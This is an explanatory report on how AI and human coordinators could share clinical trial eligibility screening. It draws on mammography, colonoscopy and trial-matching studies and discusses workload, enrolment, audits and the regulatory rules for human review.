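A hospital that switches to a new model version can't assume that a more capable model will miss fewer eligible patients. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, Mistral 7B, the smallest of three models that are now old, found 92.2% of eligible matches. GPT-4.5 found 83.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 83.3%.

A shift in the share of cases closed automatically can be a sign of confident errors. Suppose the AI normally closes 62% of 500 cases a week. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than 6.5 points, so a week at 70% needs an explanation. Perhaps a referring hospital has started sending scanned letters that the software can't read, and the system is counting the missing facts as "not met". The higher share could then be mistaken for progress. The hospital should also track the share for each criterion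 and referring hospital, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. A new source of patients is itself a reason to check, since *Answer or Defer?* (2026) found that the way a model's stated confidence fails on brain scans depends on the population.

Some changes will give no warning, so a small continuous audit is also worthwhile. Rereading 25 random rejections a week takes about four hours and covers 300 in 12 weeks. The count should restart after any of these changes.

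## What changes when experts see mostly difficult cases?

When an AI closes the easy cases, the remaining ones should take coordinators longer, have less in common, and more often end without a clear answer. Researchers have measured only part of this in trial screening. The best evidence on directing experts by AI score comes from breast screening. There, AI support reduced readings by 44% and radiologists found more cancers, although a radiologist still looked at every image.

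### A harder queue

A coordinator who spends 20 minutes on each record reads 24 in an eight-hour day. If she reviews only uncertain records and each takes 33 minutes, she will finish 14 or 15. A hospital that kept the old daily target would push her to rush the cases that most need her time.

The 33-minute figure is a guess, because studies rarely time uncertain cases separately, and the MSK-MATCH test did so only on old records. Kern cites an older study of IBM's Watson system which suggests that fast software can still require a lot of staff work. Watson took a median of 15.5 seconds per lung cancer patient, but staff had to enter data or get a clinician's interpretation 8,088 times for 102 patients, or about 79 times per patient.

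The share of eligible patients in the queue also rises or falls depending on where the hospital sets the limits for review. Of the 149 patients in the Texas study, 7% were eligible. In a review band covering scores from 1 to just under 2, 5% of patients would be eligible, compared with 20% in a band from 1 to 3. Since rare targets may be easier to miss, coordinators should know roughly what share to expect.

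Other effects are conjecture. Ordinary records show a coordinator how doctors at her hospital usually describe a fit patient. Without them, she may find it harder to judge whether Mrs. Novak's afternoon sleep is unusual. Reviewing only unclear cases all day may also be more tiring, although large numbers of easy cases are a problem too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the German screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

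Experts don't necessarily make more mistakes on harder cases. Kern's five reviewers each classified ten eligible, ten ineligible and ten ambiguous synthetic patients. They made 2 errors in 50 judgements about the ambiguous patients and 3 in 50 about the ineligible ones. Two of those 3 errors were reviewers accepting an 83-year-old when the age limit was 80. The reviewers only had to recognise ambiguity, though, and the study did not test the harder task of resolving it.

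### The MASAI trial

MASAI is a randomised trial within Sweden's breast screening programme. Its investigators call it the largest study of AI in cancer screening to date, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth expected to get each score. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or above, and radiologists were supposed to switch on these marks only after examining the mammogram themselves.

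*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers detected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) then reported the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

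| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The ASCO Post's headline slightly overstates the result on interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did achieve its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

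Difficult cases also made up a larger share of the radiologists' work. Radiologists referred images to a consensus meeting about as often per woman in both groups, but they did far fewer readings in the AI group. That group had one meeting for every 30 readings, compared with one for every 56 in the standard group. The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, so if the second readings that the AI removed were mostly quick ones, reading time fell by less.

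Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's score. They hoped that radiologists who knew the risk would recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores. The radiologists still used their own judgement. They were told to recall women with scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

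Radiologists may also have learned to use the AI better. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the gain in detection was about 20% among the first 80,033 women and not yet statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity and trust could explain the later rise to 29%, though chance could also explain it.

### What carries over to eligibility review

Trial screening could copy much of this design, including a score for allocating experts' time, evidence that reviewers open after forming a first impression, and freedom to overrule the AI. It could also follow up missed cases, although hospitals would need audits to find them.

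The biggest difference between MASAI and MSK-MATCH is whether anyone still reads a case when the AI is confident. MASAI reduced the number of readers from two to one for about 92% of mammograms, while MSK-MATCH reduced it from one to none for 62% of cases. MASAI therefore provides little evidence about how safe it is to close a case that nobody has read.

The closest equivalent in trial screening would be for one coordinator to review every record with the AI's answers filled in, and a second to review the most difficult 7%. At nine minutes a review, that would take about 160 hours for 1,000 patients. Reviewing only the uncertain 38%, at ten minutes each, would take 64 hours. The extra 96 hours would allow a person to check every rejection.

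MASAI's radiologists also kept a mostly routine workload. Under the trial's reading rules, images with a score of 10 made up about 13% of individual readings, compared with 7% if two people had read every image. A coordinator who receives only uncertain cases would see no routine ones, so the trial can't show how she would perform.

A second reader is also less useful when the problem is a missing fact, such as an ECOG score that nobody recorded, than when two radiologists can notice different things in the same mammogram. The trial also doesn't show how much of the extra detection came from how the AI allocated readers, because the AI marked suspicious areas too.

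### Do experts lose skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised the most concern about this. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out polyps during colonoscopy, using it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

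The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that this shows lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths. Osmani also says the study did not measure other changes in how the clinics worked, and asks whether doctors this experienced could lose skill in three months or had just changed their habits.

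Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase, which happened mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations done with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced. They interpret this as AI helping doctors whose unaided detection had fallen, but busier clinics or a different mix of patients could produce the same pattern.

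In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
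| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group lost skill by this measure. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may last only while doctors use AI for some of their patients. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered a Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms, and detection without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors may have improved naturally over that time, which could hide a small loss.

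On balance, the evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak. But these doctors kept examining every kind of patient, whereas a coordinator who sees only uncertain cases would stop practising on ordinary records. A hospital could copy the Polish arrangement by hiding the AI's answers for a few cases each week and tracking her accuracy. This would also show how well she could cope if the system failed.

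### Who settles an open case

An uncertain case should start with a coordinator, who can close it by pointing to a document or recorded reply that answers the question. If she can't, questions about the patient, such as how much Mrs. Novak can do in a day, go to the treating oncologist. Questions about what the protocol means, or whether an unusual patient would be safe in the trial, go to the investigator.

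Having coordinators settle the cases they can first saves the investigator's scarce time. Suppose the eligibility of 381 out of 1,000 patients is uncertain and the investigator needs five minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take the investigator about 32 hours. If coordinators settled 300 first, the remaining 81 would take less than 7 hours. Kern proposes measuring how quickly different staff reply to queries about uncertain cases and how useful their answers are.

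Some errors can be prevented without more senior staff. In Kern's test, the two reviewers who were not physicians made 4 of the 5 mistakes, but 3 of those 4 involved an age limit, a liver enzyme limit and a missing bilirubin value, all of which software can check. The fourth, guessing an ECOG score that nobody had recorded, is the one to watch for in coordinators. Asking coordinators to name the document that shows whether each criterion is met would expose such guesses.

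### Learning without easy cases

New coordinators have traditionally learned on whatever records came in, most of them straightforward. If the AI closes the straightforward ones, a beginner's first case might have two conflicting dates for a heart attack and a criterion with no clear definition. There is little direct evidence on how this affects learning. The Norwegian study hints that AI can help beginners without teaching them much. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but once it was off they found about as many as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

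A hospital can set easy cases aside for training. A new coordinator could review 100 closed cases with known answers, without seeing the AI's decisions, and then compare her decisions with the experts'. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 33 hours, or most of a working week. The right number of cases is unknown. Some should be cases the AI got wrong, so that she learns early that a label given with high confidence can be wrong.

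A beginner could also read the random sample of rejections that the hospital audits each week. This would give her ordinary records to practise on, but an experienced colleague should read the same records separately, because any wrongful rejections she missed would make the AI look safer than it is.

### What waiting costs

An uncertain case waits for a person, while a confident match can go forward the same day. The wait grows quickly as staff approach full capacity. For one coordinator, with cases arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time, a standard approximation is:

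average weeks to an answer = 1 ÷ (cases she can resolve per week − cases arriving per week)

If she can resolve 20 a week:

| Cases arriving per week | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1 working day |
| 18 | 2.5 working days |
| 19 | 5 working days |
| 19.5 | 10 working days |

At 18 cases a week, the expert still has a tenth of her time free, but her answers already take more than 48 hours on average. In the evidence Kern cites, 20% of patients had started another treatment after a 48-hour delay. Any case she passes to the investigator then waits in a second queue.

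Some patients also stop qualifying while they wait, for example because a biopsy passes the six-month limit. The queue should show when each patient's results expire and when her next treatment is due, so that the coordinator can handle the most urgent cases first.

Speed matters much less for a patient who is doing well on her current treatment. Rethinking Clinical Trials describes a matching tool at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston that often identified patients when a trial was not relevant to them. In *Identifying Oncology Clinical Trial Candidates Using Artificial Intelligence Predictions of Treatment Change* (2024), researchers piloted models that read radiology reports to predict who would soon start a new drug treatment. A hospital could use such predictions to decide which uncertain cases to review first.

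If a small trial has six places and the hospital calls confident matches immediately, patients with tidy records may fill the trial before anyone resolves the uncertain cases. When the only missing fact is quick to obtain, as with Mrs. Novak's ECOG score, the coordinator should ask for it the day the case arrives.

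## Does this division of work bring more patients into trials?

This division of work may bring more patients into trials, but no published study has yet measured enrolment when experts concentrate on the uncertain cases. Two randomised trials have measured enrolment for other uses of AI. In one, an AI system with a brief staff check nearly doubled the number of patients who joined a heart failure trial. In the other, AI-triggered emails to oncologists made no measurable difference to enrolment.

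### What each study measured

An AI system could judge Mrs. Novak's eligibility correctly, save her coordinator 20 minutes and put her name on a list, and she might still never join a trial. Most studies don't follow patients as far as enrollment. The main exceptions are the heart failure trial of RECTIFIER and the email trial at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, reported in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025).

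| Study | Accuracy of matching | Staff time | Patients or trials identified | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Parikh's randomised study | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, past records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Decision time only | Trials recommended | No |
| RECTIFIER trial | No | Equal in both groups by design | Yes | Yes |
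| Mazor and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

### The RECTIFIER trial

RECTIFIER had already done well on accuracy. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that it had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9% for overall eligibility, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for study staff. RECTIFIER cost about $0.11 per patient.

The randomised trial, published in JAMA in February 2025, tested whether this division of work helped recruitment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials* (Blood, 2025), a talk by one of the investigators, describes the design. A database query first selected 4,476 patients who appeared to qualify on facts such as age and heart function. The researchers then assigned each patient at random to manual or AI-assisted screening for the 13 criteria that required reading notes. Staff spent equal hours on the two groups each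 week.

In the AI group, staff checked only RECTIFIER's matches. Callers then invited the eligible patients from both groups. The callers did not know how each patient had been screened, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*.

| | Manual screening | AI-assisted screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,234 | 2,242 |
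| Found eligible | 284 (12.7%) | 458 (20.4%) |
| Enrolled | 19 (0.9%) | 35 (1.6%) |
| Enrolled per 100 found eligible | 6.7 | 7.6 |

HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that staff using AI established patients' eligibility at 1.78 times the manual rate, which was the study's main outcome. Enrolment was only an exploratory outcome, and the counts are small. The counts give an enrolment ratio of 1.84 between the AI-assisted and manual groups, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.05 to 3.2. AI-assisted screening therefore probably raised enrolment, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

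The gain seems to have come from reading more charts. Blood reports that 21.6% of men and 21.7% of women were eligible under manual screening, compared with 21.4% and 20.7% under AI-assisted screening. The manual figures are far above the 12.7% in the table, so they must leave out patients whose charts staff never reached. These figures imply that staff reviewed about 1,300 of the 2,234 charts in the manual group, while the AI-assisted process covered nearly all of its group.

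The similar rates also suggest that RECTIFIER did not wrongly reject many more patients than staff would have, even though nobody reviewed its rejections. Both methods could still have missed the same kinds of patients. A hospital that already reads every chart might save time with such a system without enrolling more patients.

The trial took place in one hospital group and recruited for a heart failure study that aimed to get patients onto established drugs. Patients may find that easier to accept than an experimental cancer treatment. Three of the investigators hold equity in a company called AIwithCare.

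### The notification trial

Mazor and colleagues studied 20,707 patients with solid tumours whose DNA the hospital had already sequenced. They assigned two thirds to a group whose oncologists could receive emails and one third to a control group. From January 2023 to June 2024, AI models used each new scan report to estimate whether the cancer had progressed and whether the patient would start a new drug treatment within 30 days. If both seemed likely for a patient in the email group, the oncologist received a list of trials that matched the tumour's genetics.

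| Patients | Enrolled, email group | Enrolled, control group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.20% | 2.03% |
| Flagged by the AI as ready for a trial at least once | 18.05% | 18.50% |
| Started a new drug treatment | 22.67% | 20.14% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all patients, the ratio between the groups was 1.09 (95% confidence interval about 0.89 to 1.32), and the trial was large enough for this result to make a gain like RECTIFIER's very unlikely. Among patients who started a new treatment, a larger share consented to a trial in the email group (27.5% against 23.3%), but this was one of many comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

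In 83% of survey responses, oncologists said the patient was likely to change treatment soon or had just done so, which suggests that poor timing does not explain the result. But oncologists answered only 12% of the emails, and those who answered may have been the most interested.

The trial also tested whether a human check on the AI's output affected enrolment. For half of the email group, a research assistant read the patient's record before each email went out. The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 emails, most often because the patient had uncontrolled brain metastases or no measurable disease. AI errors accounted for only 46 of the 269. Enrolment was no higher with the check than without it.

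This result is unsurprising, because the check could only remove patients from consideration. It might have helped indirectly if more accurate emails had led oncologists to pay closer attention, but their survey responses were about equally favourable with and without the check. A review of uncertain cases or rejections could add patients, but this trial did not test one.

### Why the results differ

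In the RECTIFIER trial, a caller was responsible for contacting every patient on the list, whereas in the notification trial the list went to a busy oncologist and was followed up only if that oncologist decided to act.

The starting points also differed. Manual screening for the heart failure trial left about 900 charts unread, so some eligible patients had not been considered. Dana-Farber is a major research centre, and Mazor and colleagues suggest that many of its oncologists already knew the trials in their specialty. Even in the control group, 18.5% of the patients flagged as ready for a trial enrolled in one.

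The emails were also based on a less complete match. RECTIFIER checked the trial's criteria one by one, while the notification system considered only tumour genetics, progression and likely treatment change. An earlier nine-month pilot shows how much that leaves out. Kehl (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a talk about both studies, gives the numbers:

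| Stage of the pilot | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| Tumour genetics matched a trial | 2,150 |
| Flagged by the AI as ready for a trial | 525 |
| Nurse contacted the oncologist | 74 |
| Consultation with the early-phase trials group | 10 |
| Enrolled | 5 |

Nurses ruled out 451 of the 525 flagged patients. Better matching could have spared them much of that work, but it would not have helped with the next step, where 64 of the remaining 74 patients never had a consultation.

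These explanations are plausible, but the two trials differed in too many ways to show which mattered most. A useful next experiment would give the same list of matches to oncologists in one group and to a coordinator with time to follow them up in another.

### TrialGPT 2.0: time and accuracy

TrialGPT 2.0 comes closer to this division of work because it has a middle label, "Possible Match", between "Highly Recommended" and "Low Fit". Fang and colleagues tested it on 100 patients referred to the National Cancer Institute, each with nine candidate trials. Two clinicians reviewed all 900 pairs. Each had its help for a different half of the patients, so that differences between the clinicians or the patients would not distort the comparison between reviews with and without the AI.

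With the AI, average decision time fell from 129.8 to 58.4 seconds per patient, or 55%. This includes the decisions about the nine trials but not the time spent reading about the patient. If reading a full record took another ten minutes, the total saving would be about 10%. In a separate survey, users gave the system 3.85 out of 5 for efficiency, its lowest rating, and 4.92 for the safety of its content.

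The AI helped the clinicians avoid severe reversals, in which a reviewer labelled a poor match as strong or a strong match as poor. The table shows the number of these errors.

| | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the consensus | 89.0% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Poor matches labelled strong | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Strong matches labelled poor | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| All severe reversals | 11 | 16 | 5 |

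The fall from 16 to 5 came entirely from fewer false matches. False rejections rose from 2 to 4, which is too small a change to mean much by itself. But with the illustrative weights used earlier (5 for a false match and 50 for a false rejection), the weighted total of the clinicians' severe errors would rise from 170 without the AI to 205 with it. The total number of reversals is therefore a poor guide to whether patients are better off.

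Overall agreement barely changed. The comparison with the AI alone also favours the clinicians, because their own labels helped to set the consensus.

The AI matched the consensus on only 27 of the 59 possible matches, compared with 103 of 118 strong ones and 671 of 723 poor ones. If a hospital sent experts only the pairs that the AI labelled "Possible Match", the other 32 would not reach them. Those it labelled strong might still get a quick check, but nobody would see those it labelled poor. The system used GPT-4.1, an old model, and a newer one may do better. A hospital should still test this label separately before relying on it.

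### TrialGPT 2.0 at a tumour board

Fang and colleagues also tested the system on live cases at the University of Illinois Cancer Center. A tumour board there, a regular meeting of specialists, reviews patients' molecular test results and looks for suitable trials. For 27 patients between February and July 2026, the AI and the clinicians searched separately. The board then reviewed both lists and chose which trials to recommend.

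Of the board's 54 recommendations, the AI alone had found 37, the clinicians alone had found 9, and both had found 8. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21. The search covered up to 1,871 trials, more than a clinician could reasonably read for each patient.

A second search by another clinician might also have found extra trials, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain required AI. Fang and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone contacted the patients, or whether the patients consented or enrolled.

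For three patients, every recommended trial came from the clinicians alone:

- One patient's record showed earlier chemotherapy, so the AI ruled out a trial for untreated patients. The clinicians saw that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer. The lung cancer itself was effectively untreated.
- Another trial required the cancer to have progressed on a particular drug, with no other treatment since. The patient had received one in between, and the AI rejected the trial. The clinicians kept it because it was a strong match for the tumour's biomarkers.
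- A third patient was frail and had advanced dementia, so the AI ranked several biologically relevant trials lower. The clinicians still thought the trials worth discussing.

The first case is the clearest example of useful expert judgement, because the clinicians understood why the patient had received the treatment. In the second, the AI applied the written criterion correctly, and the patient might still fail formal screening. But if no one had reviewed the AI's rejections and low-ranked matches, none of the three patients would have had a recommended trial.

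### Eligible but not recommended

The AI proposed 339 patient-trial pairs to the tumour board. The clinicians considered 12 of them ineligible and recommended 45, leaving 282 that were eligible but not recommended. The AI would therefore score 96% on these pairs for eligibility but 13% for useful recommendations.

An eligible patient may have a better option than a trial. The clinicians did not choose trials when standard treatment or a more precisely targeted drug seemed preferable, or when there was little evidence that the tumour's biomarker predicted a benefit. They also did not choose intensive treatments for frail patients, or treatment trials when the board's question was about diagnosis.

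Suppose Mrs. Novak's oncologist gives her an ECOG score of 1, so she meets every criterion for the phase I trial. The oncologist could still advise against enrolling if an effective standard treatment is available. Mrs. Novak might also decline because she would rather not travel for extra tests. Neither decision would mean the AI had made a mistake.

The gap between eligible and recommended trials depends on the setting. In TrialGPT 2.0's tests on 188 past cases from four other groups, clinicians considered about 87% of the top-ranked trials eligible and recommended about 83%. The tumour board was choosing a short list from many plausible trials, so it had to leave most of them out.

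A hospital can record some of its preferences in advance. TrialGPT 2.0 accepts local instructions, such as favouring treatment trials over diagnostic ones. But the hospital should keep "eligible" and "recommended" as separate labels. Otherwise a coordinator may mistake a clinician's decision not to recommend a trial for an AI error, and auditors would later count it as one.

### Is matching still the main obstacle?

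Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, argue that matching is no longer the main obstacle to enrolment. They run an AI unit at a cancer centre in Jerusalem and have built matching tools. In their experience, well-matched patients often don't enrol because the clinic has no time or plan for acting on the match. A consent discussion usually takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. Patients may also face extra travel, tests and insurance paperwork, or may prefer standard treatment.

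In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem* (2026), a commentary in ASCO AI in Oncology, the oncologist Charles Jiang puts matching at about 20% of the problem. The number is rhetorical, but Jiang identifies a real financial burden on doctors outside research hospitals, who often work through a trial's requirements without pay while their income depends on how many patients they see.

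Others still see matching patients to trials as the bottleneck. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) says that manual screening takes about 120 minutes per patient and attributes low enrolment to this work rather than to a shortage of trials.

The RECTIFIER trial suggests that both views can be right. Enrolment is roughly a product:

patients enrolled = eligible patients × share identified × share of those who join

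Manual screening left about 40% of the charts unread, so identifying patients was a serious obstacle, and removing it helped. With the AI, almost all the remaining losses came after patients were found eligible, since 423 of those 458 patients had not enrolled by the end of the trial. If RECTIFIER still missed 7.7% of eligible patients, as in the earlier accuracy test, finding every eligible patient would have added only about 3 enrolments. Raising the share of identified eligible patients who enrolled from 7.6% to 15% would have added about 34.

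The notification trial is weaker evidence than Yaacov and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a test of near-expert matching, but the matching did not check most of the trials' criteria. It shows that sending oncologists a partial match is not enough to bring more patients into trials at a centre where they already know many of the trials. Yaacov and colleagues do acknowledge that it tested only one way of delivering the information.

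How a hospital uses the time it saves may therefore matter as much as the matching. In the earlier budget for 1,000 pairs, reviewing only the uncertain cases at ten minutes each saved about 269 hours compared with manual screening. That would cover about 180 consent discussions of 90 minutes, if coordinators are allowed to lead them. Yaacov and colleagues also propose using AI to prepare referrals, write plain summaries for patients and record why people decline. A hospital could start with those records, because they would show where it is losing patients.

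### The studies that could settle it

The prospective MSK-MATCH study is the most direct test of this division of work. The system did well on past records, and the team planned to start using it with new breast radiation oncology patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering in January 2026. The AI screens every patient with an upcoming first visit and passes some cases to a coordinator, who verifies its predictions and resolves ambiguities. Each doctor then receives one summary report before the week's clinic, so they can discuss a suitable trial with the patient during the visit.

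Doctors alternate monthly between this workflow and their usual practice. The main outcome is the share of patients who join a breast radiation oncology treatment trial within 60 days of their first visit. The team will also compare how many patient-trial pairs are screened and the cost per pair, and will interview doctors and coordinators at the end.

The target is 2,500 visits. The team planned an interim analysis after 1,250 visits and expected to reach that point in June 2026. No results were publicly available by early December 2026.

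Monthly alternation lets us compare each doctor's results with and without the AI workflow, but the effects may spill over from one month to the next. A doctor who learns about a trial from a report in March may mention it to patients in April, when the workflow is off. This would make the workflow look less useful than it is.

The study also has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.57 percentage points, or about 20 extra enrolments among 1,250 patients. It could easily miss a gain as small as the 0.7 points in the RECTIFIER trial. If enrolment rises, the study will not show whether the cause was the focus on uncertain cases, the screening of every patient or the timely reports, because usual practice includes none of them.

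Dana-Farber has planned a second randomised trial of notifications, using a ranked list from a newer matching system. According to a registry copy at Syfrah, the trial aims to include 70,000 participants and is expected to finish in June 2030. The main outcome will be the share of new drug treatments that patients receive as part of a trial. This avoids a weakness of the first trial, whose main comparison included thousands of patients who did not need a new treatment.

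## Which decisions need a clinician however confident the AI is?

A clinician should check any eligibility decision that could seriously injure the patient if it is wrong, even when the AI is almost certain. In trials, this applies most clearly to safety exclusions, for which good clinical practice already makes the investigator responsible. Trial rules give much less protection to patients whom an AI wrongly rejects. Insurance rules, by contrast, tend to require a clinician to review denials.

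### Uncertainty and harm

Mrs. Novak's missing ECOG score needs a person's review because the AI has no answer. The harm an error could do is a separate reason for review. Suppose her trial excludes patients with a recent heart attack because the drug can weaken the heart, and the AI is 99% certain that she has not had one. The case doesn't look ambiguous, but even if the 99% figure is accurate, 1 in 100 such patients has had a recent heart attack, and the drug could kill that patient.

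The rule for when to skip review can take this into account through the weight it gives a false match. Earlier examples counted a false match as equivalent to 5 reviews, assuming that formal screening would catch many of the errors. The final decision before treatment has no later check, so a false match there should count for far more. The table shows how certain the AI would have to be for the rule to favor skipping the review. The last column shows how many of the AI's answers a hospital would have to check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that it is that accurate.

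| Cost of wrongly treating a patient, in reviews | Certainty needed to skip review | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 14 |
| 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | about 30,000 |

At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 167 hours, which is little work to prevent a life-threatening mistake. But few hospitals could check 3,000 of one model's answers about recent heart attacks, so a confidence label of 0.999 might be right, but most hospitals would have no good evidence for it.

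Meeting the written criteria also doesn't guarantee that treatment is safe. If Mrs. Novak became breathless last month and the protocol doesn't mention breathlessness, the AI could correctly report that she meets every criterion, but her investigator could still decide not to give her the drug. In Targeted Oncology's *Human Oversight in the Era of AI-Enabled Trial Matching* (2026), Shaalan Beg, who works on these tools at the company ConcertAI, says that AI cannot currently determine eligibility or manage consent independently in most cancer trials.

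### Where to put the check

A doctor still doesn't have to read every record at prescreening, because the investigator can check the safety exclusions when confirming eligibility, provided she looks at the evidence and not just at the AI's label. Suppose the AI misses a recent heart attack in 50 of 10,000 matched patients. If the investigator searches the cardiology records and catches 90% of these errors, 5 patients will wrongly get the drug, compared with 25 if she relies on the words "not present" and catches only half.

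The extra work is modest if it covers only a few criteria. If 80 of 1,000 patients match and the investigator needs five minutes to check the safety exclusions for each match, the total is less than seven hours. The sponsor could mark these exclusions in the protocol before recruitment starts, so nobody has to decide case by case whether a confident AI answer is safe to accept.

The harm a wrong rejection could do can also justify reviewing one the AI is confident about. A patient with no standard treatment left may lose her last option if the AI gets the date of a heart attack wrong. Clinicians may not be able to read every rejection, but they could read those where a single criterion, which the AI judged from free text, ruled out such a patient.

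### What good clinical practice requires

Three sets of rules are relevant, but only good clinical practice clearly covers trial screening today.

| Rules | Do they cover trial screening? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E6(R3), good clinical practice | Yes, in drug trials meant to support an application to regulators | In effect in the EU since 23 July 2025; US guidance since 9 September 2025 |
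| US guidance on clinical decision support | Unclear | Not legally binding; current version dated 29 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only if the tool counts as high-risk | Not yet applicable; starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the tool |

The *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), from the EU's medicines regulator, EMA, leaves the investigator with ultimate responsibility for delegated work. It also states that a qualified physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator should be responsible for medical decisions related to the trial. In some cases, a dentist or another qualified professional can take this role. Deciding that someone with a history of heart disease can safely take an experimental drug is surely such a medical decision.

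The investigator should also review, in good time, outside data that can affect eligibility, such as other institutions' records. For Mrs. Novak, this would include the letter from the cardiologist at another hospital. An investigator who assumes that the AI has retrieved every such letter is still responsible if it has missed one.

The guideline does not require her to repeat all the work she delegates. Her oversight should be proportionate to the risk to participants and the importance of the data, which fits with closely checking the few exclusions that are dangerous to miss and checking the rest more lightly. Sponsors should also identify in advance the factors critical to protecting participants, and they could naturally mark the safety exclusions as part of that planning.

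Whoever deploys the software is responsible for it. A hospital that introduces a system specifically for trials should validate it for that purpose before use, even if another company built it. This validation should cover protocol-specific settings as well as standard functions, so a vendor's accuracy figures from other trials would not be enough. Later changes also need validation according to their risk.

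The guideline's legal force varies. In the United States it is a recommendation and creates no enforceable duties of its own, as Bieze (2025) points out in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*. Separate US regulations do require investigators to follow the protocol and protect the people in their care.

Most of these duties protect people who join a trial, so they don't cover a patient whom the AI rejects at prescreening. The closest protection for such a patient is a principle that trial designs should not unnecessarily exclude particular populations. That could help if a protocol barred everyone over 65 without good reason, but it would do little for a patient whose letter the AI misread.

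### The US guidance on decision support

The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, has a different concern. A 2016 law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
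2. It works with medical information, such as test results and discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends showing patient-specific information and anything missing from the record, much like the screen described earlier for Mrs. Novak. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026) say the agency also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. They cite automation bias, which gets worse when a professional has no time to consider other information.

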